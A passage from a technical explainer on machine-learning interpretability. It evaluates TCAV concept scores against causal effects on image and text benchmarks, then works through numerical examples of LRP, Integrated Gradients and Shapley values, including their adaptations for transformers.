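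Rahman and colleagues also compared TCAV's concept rankings across classifiers. Between two classifiers of the same design, trained from different random starting points, the average rank correlation was 0.32. With the generated pictures, the average correlation was 0.88, so real differences between the classifiers are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between TCAV's rankings.

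## Tests and uses of TCAV

To check whether TCAV scores reflect what a model uses, researchers need models where they can measure the use of a concept in another way. Kim and colleagues trained the first such models for their 2018 paper. Later researchers changed a concept in the input, measured how the model's output changed, and compared the result with TCAV's.

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues wrote a caption at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them, varying how reliable the captions were. For one network, every caption was correct, so each cab picture carried the word "cab". For two others, random words such as "rabbit" replaced some of the correct captions, and for the fourth they replaced all of them. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

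They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. They concluded that a network relied on the picture if it stayed accurate, and on the caption if its accuracy fell. They used these results as an approximate ground truth for the TCAV scores of two concepts, the image and the caption. The examples for the image concept were pictures of the class, and those for the caption concept were captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

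For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the score for the image concept. This is better evidence that TCAV works than a plausible score for zebras, because the networks differed in how much they relied on the picture, and the scores matched those differences.

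The test is small, with four networks and three classes, and its ground truth is imperfect because accuracy on images without captions doesn't show whether the image or the caption has more effect when both are present. Suppose a recognisable cab adds 3 to the "cab" logit, the word "cab" adds 5, and the network answers "cab" whenever the logit is above 2. The network would correctly classify every cab without a caption, even though the caption has the larger effect when both are present. The concept examples were also unusually clean because shuffling the pixels removed everything except the caption, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs of a concept.

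Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used the networks with fully reliable and fully random captions. Each person completed six tasks for one network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the person looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

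Participants identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 300 tasks, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing. Participants were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

The study shows that people struggle to compare two concepts by eye, at least with these two kinds of map. Participants had to weigh a small caption against a much larger object. Adding up the relevance inside each region, much as Bach and colleagues did with boxes around objects, would have given them two numbers to compare. The study doesn't show that people understand TCAV scores better than the maps, because no participant read any scores.

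### Findings on image networks and eye disease

Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image networks widely used at the time. "Red" had a high score for fire engines, "stripes" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Female" had a high score for aprons, and one racial group had a high score for ping-pong balls, which agreed with an earlier study of biases in image networks. The highest-scoring concept for dumbbells was "arms". Other researchers had already found that images generated to excite a network's "dumbbell" neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

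The dumbbell result is the most convincing of these because a different method pointed to the same association. The apron result is harder to interpret. Pictures of women can differ from the reference pictures in clothing, hair and setting, and the CAV for "female" may include all of these. Testing whether the wearer's gender affects the "apron" logit would require changing only the person in the picture.

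In one of their own checks, the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations matched a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were all pinstripes. They took this as a sign that the CAV reflected its concept, since chief executives often wear suits. But it also means a TCAV score for "CEO" would partly measure the effect of business clothing.

In the medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to an unrelated one. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less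 weight for grade 1.

The score matches a known error but doesn't fully explain it. A high score for grade 1 means that moving towards the aneurysm concept raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself would make the network choose grade 1 more often. The aneurysms would cause the observed error only if they raised the grade 2 logit by more. TCAV scores can't show this, because they are based on the signs of the sensitivities and not their sizes. An analyst would need to compare the sensitivities of the two logits or, better, edit the aneurysms out of the photographs and see whether the grade changed.

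### Why sensitivity is not the effect of changing the concept

Let $x$ be a picture and $x'$ the same picture with only the concept changed. The change moves the activations by $\Delta = f_l(x') - f_l(x)$, and its effect on the logit of class $k$ is

$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \Delta) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) .$$

If $\Delta$ is small, this is approximately $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot \Delta$. TCAV uses the same gradient but replaces $\Delta$ with the CAV $v$. The result can be wrong if $v$ and $\Delta$ point in different directions, or if $\Delta$ is so large that the slope changes along the way. TCAV also uses the same $v$ for every picture, although adding stripes to a horse may move the activations in a different direction than adding them to a sofa.

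In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including TCAV's lead author Been Kim, gave a simple example of the problem. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0.

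The correlation in the examples can produce this result, as with red and triangles in Elements. If the two classes are equally common, 90% of green bars are vertical but only 10% of red ones are, so the CAV for green also points towards vertical bars. The "vertical" logit can then rise along the CAV even if the network ignores colour. Using the same proportion of vertical bars in both sets of examples would avoid this.

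Part of the disagreement may also come from comparing a logit with a probability. If green raised a two-class network's logit from 8 to 9, the probability would rise only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. An analyst who measured probabilities would find almost no effect. A positive TCAV sensitivity would still be correct because the logit rose, though an effect that small doesn't matter for most practical purposes.

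### Comparing TCAV with causal effects on images

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid do(C = 0)] ,$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's predicted probability for a class and $C$ records whether the concept is present. The notation $do(C = 1)$ means that somebody puts the concept into the picture and leaves everything else alone. This differs from selecting pictures that already contain the concept, because those may also differ in other ways.

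The researchers could compute this effect exactly for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class and trained a new network each time.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
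| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues concluded that TCAV overstates the importance of correlated concepts. But the two columns are on different scales, since even a tiny effect can give a TCAV score of 1. It is fairer to compare the order of the values, and within each half of the table, the TCAV scores never fall as the causal effect rises.

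But the scores distinguish poorly between moderate and strong effects, since every effect from 0.33 to 0.69 has a score of at least 0.94. They also fail when the effect is zero. The bar network that ignored colour after training on a 90% correlation scored 1.0, the same as the network with an effect of 0.58.

The same pattern appeared with photographs of celebrities. The networks classified people as men or women, and the concept was blonde hair. The researchers could not change the hair exactly, so they edited its colour with StarGAN, an existing image generator. In the least biased case, the estimated effect was 0.05 and the TCAV score was 0.76.

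For pictures that can't be edited directly, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. With the pasted object, the better of their two estimates was within about 0.06 of the true effect for every network. The other was sometimes far too low, such as 0.35 when the true effect was 0.69. A generator can also learn the correlations in its training pictures, so if bicycles usually appear with cars, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

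*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also found a disagreement, using a model that judges whether a face is attractive. According to TCAV, gaining arched eyebrows was the most beneficial change for both men and women. But the researchers got a contrasting result when they estimated how likely the prediction was to change if a generator altered only the eyebrows. They suggested that TCAV had picked up concepts that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

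### Comparing TCAV with causal effects on text

Editing one concept in a text is easier, because a person can rewrite a sentence. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance in a review and keep everything else the same. An edit could make an opinion positive or negative, or remove it. The final collection has 15,089 texts, each with a star rating from five people.

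The researchers trained language models to predict the ratings. For each pair of texts, the true effect was the change in the model's predicted probability for each class. They adapted TCAV to predict these changes by using the sensitivity of each class's output instead of counting signs, and mapped each value into the range from $-1$ to $1$. They compared the adapted TCAV with a random guess and with a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired opinions and takes the difference between the model's two predictions.

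The table shows the average errors for BERT, a language model from 2018. The direction error is the cosine distance between the predicted and true changes. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The size error compares only the lengths of the two changes, and the overall error is the length of the difference between them.

| Task | Error | Random guess | TCAV | Similar review |
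|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five star ratings | Direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Five star ratings | Size | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Five star ratings | Overall | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Positive or negative | Direction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Positive or negative | Size | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Positive or negative | Overall | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

TCAV's direction error was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models and all three versions of the task, no better than chance. Its overall error looks better, possibly only because it predicted almost no change. The size error and the overall error are equal when the predicted change is zero, and TCAV's are nearly equal. In the version with five star ratings, errors of 0.78 and 0.82 imply that the predicted changes were typically about 0.04 in length, while the true ones were about 0.8.

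The adaptation put TCAV at a disadvantage. The CAV for "food" separated reviews that gave any opinion of the food from reviews that gave none, so it grouped praise with complaints. TCAV also had no information about whether an edit would make the opinion positive, make it negative or remove it. A method that predicts the same change for an edit and its reverse will be right about one and wrong about the other, and its direction errors will average 1. To measure the effect of good food, an analyst would instead use positive reviews as concept examples and negative ones as references.

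The missing information only partly explains this result. Another method, which erases the concept from the activations, also had no information about the intended edit, and its direction error was 0.59 for BERT with five star ratings. The test therefore shows that this version of TCAV cannot predict the effect of an edit on a single review. It is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary TCAV score, with well-chosen examples, gives the right sign for a whole class.

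One response was to train the explanation method on edited texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the one being explained, on both original texts and approximations of their edited versions. This requires far more data than a CAV, but it directly trains the second model to capture the effect of an edit.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argued that people's edits only approximate what would have happened if the concept had been different. They wrote a causal model for each of three tasks: predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diagnosing a disease from forum posts, and rating job applicants from personal statements. When they changed one concept, they recalculated the concepts that depend on it and had the language model GPT-4o write the new text.

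They used CAVs as inputs to ConceptSHAP, a method that divides a model's performance among several concepts. They scored each method by the share of concept pairs that it put in the right order of importance, for which guessing would give 0.5. The averages were:

| Task | ConceptSHAP with CAVs | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against nurses | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Disease | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Job applicants | 0.45 | 0.78 |

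The best method used a language model trained on the task to find similar texts that already had the desired value of the concept. The ConceptSHAP averages come from three models with only 21 or 28 concept pairs each, so a result below 0.5 may be due to chance, but the gap between ConceptSHAP and the best method is large. ConceptSHAP combines the CAVs in its own way, so these results don't directly test TCAV scores.

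The two text benchmarks also measure different effects. In Toker and colleagues' model of job applicants, gender affects the rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change the education described in the statement, and the measured effect includes both changes. Abraham and colleagues asked their writers to change one concept and keep everything else fixed. An analyst who tests a hiring model for bias needs to decide which effect matters before choosing the examples for a CAV.

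### Finding and removing spurious correlations

A model relies on a spurious correlation when it uses a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no causal link to it, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures. TCAV can test whether a model uses such a feature if the analyst already suspects it and has examples of the feature. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes another way to audit models for these shortcuts, notes that scores based on CAVs also include the effects of correlated concepts. This is especially serious when testing for shortcuts, because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the features the model should use.

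Analysts also use CAVs to correct a model after they have found the shortcut. One method, P-ClArC, removes the part of the activations that lies along the shortcut's CAV. In its simplest form, this replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\, v .$$

With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (2, 1)$, the dot product is $2$ and the new activations are $(0.8, -0.6)$, which have no component along $v$. A related method, RR-ClArC, trains the model further instead of editing its activations, and penalizes the model's sensitivity along the CAV during this training. Pahde and colleagues used such a penalty to make networks rely less on timestamps.

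*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared both methods with three others on image tasks. The conditions were deliberately difficult, with little training data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the data used to tune the methods. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses no CAV, was the most consistent. It adds edited pictures to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

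Both CAV methods need labels that show which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels automatically by grouping similar heatmaps, but this had trouble with complex features and with shortcuts that were almost perfectly correlated with the class. When the correlation is that strong, very few pictures contain one without the other, and an analyst needs such pictures to separate the shortcut's direction from the class's.

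### Medical models

Medical researchers often use TCAV to check whether a model relies on the signs that doctors use. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* describes a model that detects weak pumping of the left ventricle from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers built nine sets of concept examples from a public collection of such recordings and computed a TCAV score for each concept in several parts of the network.

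Scores that agree with medical knowledge are weak evidence that the model uses a particular sign. Signs of the same disease tend to occur in the same patients, so their CAVs are likely to overlap. The melanoma study also found plausible scores despite poor CAVs.

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* dealt with this problem when choosing examples. The concepts were polyps and surgical instruments, which often appear in the same pictures of the bowel. Each set had 45 pictures, and the researchers included 20 pictures with instruments in both the positive and the negative sets for polyps. They balanced polyps the same way in the sets for instruments. This is the same remedy as using equal proportions of vertical bars among the red and green examples, but it works only for concepts the researchers know about and can label.

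The researchers repeated this for 20 pairs of sets per concept. They then used the CAVs to find the channels with the largest average weights and examined those channels with a relevance method, so they did not have to rely on a TCAV score alone.

For models that combine images with text, *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* suggests testing a concept such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) separately in the image part and the text part, then again after the two are combined. The review warns that agreement with medical vocabulary is not enough if the same words reveal the diagnosis. For example, a CAV made from reports that contain both the finding and the diagnosis may represent the diagnosis itself.

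Despite these examples, concept-based methods are still uncommon in medical imaging, according to *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*. The survey suggests this may be because users have to supply the example sets. An expert has to spend time collecting the sets and more time balancing them for other concepts.

### Language models and steering

TCAV needs a score to explain, and a language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes to score. Analysts therefore usually apply it to a language model trained for classification, or choose a word whose logit to explain. They also need the model's activations and gradients, so Toker and colleagues could test CAVs only on models they could run themselves, and not on GPT-4o, which they used through its developer's service.

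*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies TCAV to a model that predicts how students interact with teaching videos. The concepts come from a theory of how people learn from words and pictures. The researchers trained each CAV 25 times, with different divisions of the examples into training and test sets, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. They applied a Bonferroni correction for all 150 combinations of layer and concept, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0003 and is much stricter than Kim and colleagues' correction for two hypotheses. However, the 25 runs reuse the same examples, so their scores are not independent and the test can still give p-values that are too small.

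Many researchers use concept directions in language models for a different purpose, called steering. They add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is running, so that layer $l$ passes on

$$f_l(x) + \alpha v$$

instead of $f_l(x)$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and can be negative. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work that uses such vectors to guide the text a model writes, or to change traits such as honesty and sentiment. TCAV leaves the model's output unchanged and only computes the slope of a logit. For a very small $\alpha$, steering changes the logit by about $\alpha S(x)$, but useful steering normally takes larger steps, for which the slope can be a poor guide.

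Steering can test whether a direction affects the output, provided the test allows for side effects. A large push may disturb the model and change the probability of many words at once. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this when testing directions meant to represent whether a statement is true. The researchers move the activations along such a direction, measure the change in the log-probability of correct words and of random words, and report the difference between the two changes as the effect. If the log-probability rises by 1.2 for correct words and by 0.9 for random ones, the effect is 0.3. The researchers also found that the same steering strength $\alpha$ had effects of very different sizes for different directions, so comparing directions at one fixed strength can be misleading.

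Steering along a direction can work even if the model doesn't rely on that direction for ordinary inputs. A large push may move the activations much further along the direction than any real input does, so sensitivity and contribution can differ here too.

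## Relevance scores for a single prediction

Relevance pooling starts from scores that divide one prediction among the model's input features. Three common ways to compute them are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. These methods give the same scores for simple linear models but can give different scores for neural networks, and any differences carry over into the pooled averages.

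### Linear models and baselines

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, usually a class logit, and let $R_i$ be the relevance of feature $i$ for one data point. A linear model computes

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b .$$

Each feature has its own term, so feature $i$ receives $R_i = w_i x_i$. If the bias $b$ is zero, the scores add up to the output, a property called conservation.

These scores measure each feature from zero, which is not always a sensible starting point. Suppose a model without a bias scores a patient's risk of readmission from age, earlier admissions and home nursing. The table compares a baseline of zero with a baseline that represents a typical patient:

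| Feature | Weight | Patient | Relevance from zero | Typical patient | Relevance from typical patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.02 | 70 | 1.4 | 65 | 0.1 |
| Earlier admissions | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Home nursing (1 = yes) | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Sum** | | | **2.0** | | **0.2** |

Age has the largest score in the first comparison because the baseline is a newborn. In the second, each feature's score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where the baseline $x'$ is a typical patient, and the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x') = 2.0 - 1.8 = 0.2$. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first accounts for the patient's whole output and the second for its difference from a typical patient's.

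Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare using a baseline to imagining what would have happened without a cause, which is how people assign blame. They recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition, because the scores then add up to roughly the model's output for the input being explained.

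### Why a gradient is not a contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution, as in the earlier example of $2x_1 + 5x_2$. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contributions from a zero baseline in a linear model, but it can fail in a nonlinear one. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x) .$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though $x$ caused the whole change.

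Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. In their review, Samek and colleagues ran the image network VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output did.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP produced the heatmaps of sheep and horses described earlier. It first runs the network forwards and stores every activation. It then takes the output neuron's value as that neuron's relevance and passes this relevance backwards, one layer at a time, to the input features.

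Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in one layer, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next. The simplest rule, LRP-0, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j} \, R_j .$$

The denominator is the total input to neuron $j$, and the fraction is the share of it that came from neuron $i$. The rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed on the forward pass.

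Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad f = 2a_1 + a_2 .$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the forward pass gives $a_1 = 4$, $a_2 = 3$ and $f = 11$. In the backward pass, the first hidden neuron receives a relevance of $2 \times 4 = 8$ and the second receives $3$. The first neuron got $2$ from each input, so it splits its relevance equally between them. The second got $-1$ from $x_1$ and $4$ from $x_2$, so it passes $-1/3$ of its relevance to $x_1$ and $4/3$ to $x_2$.

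| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **11** | **3** | **8** |

The relevance adds up to 11 in every layer. With a bias, the input features' relevance no longer adds up to the output. If the first hidden neuron had a bias of $1$, its activation would be $5$, the output would be $13$ and the neuron's relevance would be $10$. It would pass $4$ to each input and leave $2$ with the bias, so the inputs' scores would still add up to $11$, which is $2$ less than the output.

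Some rules are designed to lose some of the relevance. LRP-ε adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, which keeps it away from zero and weakens the relevance that passes through neurons with small or conflicting inputs. If we use $\varepsilon = 1$, an unusually large value, for the two hidden neurons in the original network, the scores are $2.45$ and $6.2$. They add up to $8.65$, and the remaining $2.35$ is lost.

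Another family of rules, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the version with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a neuron passes relevance only to the neurons that contributed positively. The second hidden neuron then gives all $3$ units to $x_2$, and the final scores are $4$ and $7$. These also add up to 11, so conservation alone does not determine how much credit each feature should get.

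Analysts often combine LRP rules. For image networks, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) suggests LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output, and rules that favour positive contributions for the convolutional layers, where the effects of individual pixels are hard to separate.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The score for feature $i$ is

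$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, dt .$$

In the example that flattens at $x = 1$, the slope is $1$ for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and $0$ for the second half. The average slope is $0.5$, and multiplying it by the distance of $2$ gives a score of $1$, which equals the full change in the output.

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ if the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points, so the sum is approximate. An analyst can compare the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$ to check whether there are enough points.

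The baseline can also hide a feature, because the score is zero whenever $x_i = x'_i$, whatever the gradient. If the baseline is a black image, a completely black pixel always gets zero relevance, even if the model recognises an object by its black parts.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. To explain a prediction, an analyst starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature receives the change in output at the moment it is switched. Because this change can depend on which features came earlier, the method averages it over all possible orders:

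$$R_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \big] .$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order, and $x_S$ has the actual values for the features in $S$ and the baseline values for the rest. In each order, the steps lead from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

For the two-neuron network with a baseline of zero, the output is $0$ with neither feature, $4$ with $x_1$ alone, $8$ with $x_2$ alone and $11$ with both.

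| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 4 | 7 |
| $x_2$ first | 3 | 8 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **7.5** |

Computing every order is impossible for an image. Even a sample of orders takes a lot of computation, because each order requires one model evaluation per feature, or 10,000 evaluations for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

A feature can also be removed in more than one way. SHAP, as originally defined, averages the prediction over data points that share the known feature values. Its scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this can credit a feature the model never uses. In the paper's example, the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Almost all records have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ or $2$, but one rare record has $x = 5$ and $y =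 5$. The model outputs $25$ for that record, compared with an average of about $2.5$. Either value alone identifies the record, so $x$ and $y$ each receive about $11.25$. With a fixed baseline, $x$ would receive zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the fixed baseline for this reason. But it requires evaluating the model on mixtures of the baseline and the input, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

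### When the methods agree

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same fixed baseline both give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The slope is the same everywhere and a feature's effect does not depend on the others, so the result does not depend on the path used by Integrated Gradients or the order in which features are added for Shapley values. LRP-0 gives $w_i x_i$, so all three methods agree if the baseline is zero.

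In a nonlinear model, both can matter. The methods gave these scores for the two-neuron network:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 8 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The Shapley values differ from the Integrated Gradients scores because one of the orders passes through the point $(1, 0)$, where the second hidden neuron is inactive. That neuron is active everywhere on the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$ except at the start.

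LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients match here because, as Samek and colleagues show, both equal gradient times input in any ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero. With biases, their scores can differ. For the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give $x$ a score of $1$, while LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the constant and gives $x$ a score of $0$.

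Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree more sharply on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller value determines the output all along the path. The Shapley values are $0.5$ each, because the output stays at zero until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

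Mathematical proofs do not settle which method to use either. Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs depend on a class of methods and a path chosen in advance. Shapley values also have a uniqueness proof, but it does not specify how to remove a feature.

LRP's speed is a practical reason to choose it for large datasets. In Samek and colleagues' test on VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, while Integrated Gradients, with 25 evaluations per image, produced 5.8. At those rates, 10,000 images would take about 50 seconds with LRP and 29 minutes with Integrated Gradients.

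### What changes in transformers

The transformer, the usual design for language models, contains steps that LRP's original rules do not cover. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses attention to move information between them. The attention output for token $j$ is a weighted sum

$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i ,$$

where the value vector $V_i$ carries information from token $i$ and the attention weight $A_{ji}$ sets how much of it token $j$ receives. Unlike the fixed weights of an ordinary layer, $A_{ji}$ also depends on the input.

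Suppose an attention weight of $0.5$ multiplies a value of $4$, and the result, $2$, has a relevance of $2$. Gradient times input assigns $2$ to the weight and $2$ to the value, which doubles the total. One fix is to treat the attention weight as a constant and give all the relevance to the value. Another, used in a variant called AttnLRP, is to give half to each and then trace the weight's half back through the calculation that produced the weight.

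Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They subtract the mean of a token's activations and divide by their standard deviation, so doubling all the activations leaves the output essentially unchanged. The slope in that direction is therefore close to zero, and gradient times input adds up to almost nothing. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the usual corrections:

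| Part of the transformer | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Attention | treat the attention weights as constants |
| Normalisation | treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| Smooth activation functions | pass the relevance through unchanged |
| Products of two activations (gates) | give half the relevance to each |

Arras, Puri and colleagues proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that such rules need no special backward pass. An analyst can mark the chosen quantities as constants, which doesn't change the model's predictions, then compute the gradient with ordinary software and multiply it by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this method and then averages the absolute scores over a dataset.

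Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested whether the corrections improve on raw gradients. They replaced the activations of individual components in language models with activations from a different prompt and measured how the output changed. They then predicted these changes with ordinary gradients and with LRP's modified ones. In the most striking case, one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for LRP. The task was narrow, consisting of 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object.

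It is less clear how to treat attention. Arras and colleagues took sentences where a model had correctly chosen a singular or plural verb, and checked whether either of the two most relevant tokens was part of the verb's subject.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
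| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

Both LRP variants did far better than gradient times input, but neither was best for every model, and the researchers could not explain why. The test also assumes that the models rely on the grammatical subject, which is plausible but not certain.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two variants with the effect of hiding one token at a time. For BERT on short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. However, hiding single tokens is an imperfect standard for measuring contributions. If the output is $x_1 x_2 x_3 = 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, setting any one feature to zero removes all 24 units, so the three effects add up to 72.

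You et al. used this product to show another weakness of splitting relevance in half. The scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $6$, $6$ and $12$ if the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but $12$, $6$ and $6$ if it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, even though the function is the same. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline give each feature $8$ in both cases.

Treating attention weights as constants avoids this split but leaves out part of the computation. The scores then explain what the model did with the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that this simplification helped in an image transformer. On a measure of how well the relevance falls on the object, its method scored 0.711 with constant attention weights and 0.624 with the full gradient through attention.

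Transformers also need information about word order, and some add it to each token's vector at the input. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores for the tokens alone then break conservation, because part of the relevance belongs to the positions. If an entry of the combined vector is $4$, with $3$ from the token and $1$ from its position, a relevance of $8$ splits into $6$ for the token and $2$ for the position. The paper's final scores combine the two parts but keep only positive contributions, so they no longer add up to the output. An analyst who needs conservation for pooling would have to keep the negative contributions too.

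## Averaging relevance across a dataset

A dataset of 10,000 patients with 40 measurements each produces 400,000 relevance scores, too many to read one by one. Pooling them can show, for example, how much the blood tests together contributed to the predictions for patients over 70.

### The pooling formula

Samek and colleagues derive pooling by treating the model's total output over a dataset as one quantity to explain. For $N$ data points, this total is

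$$g(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n) .$$

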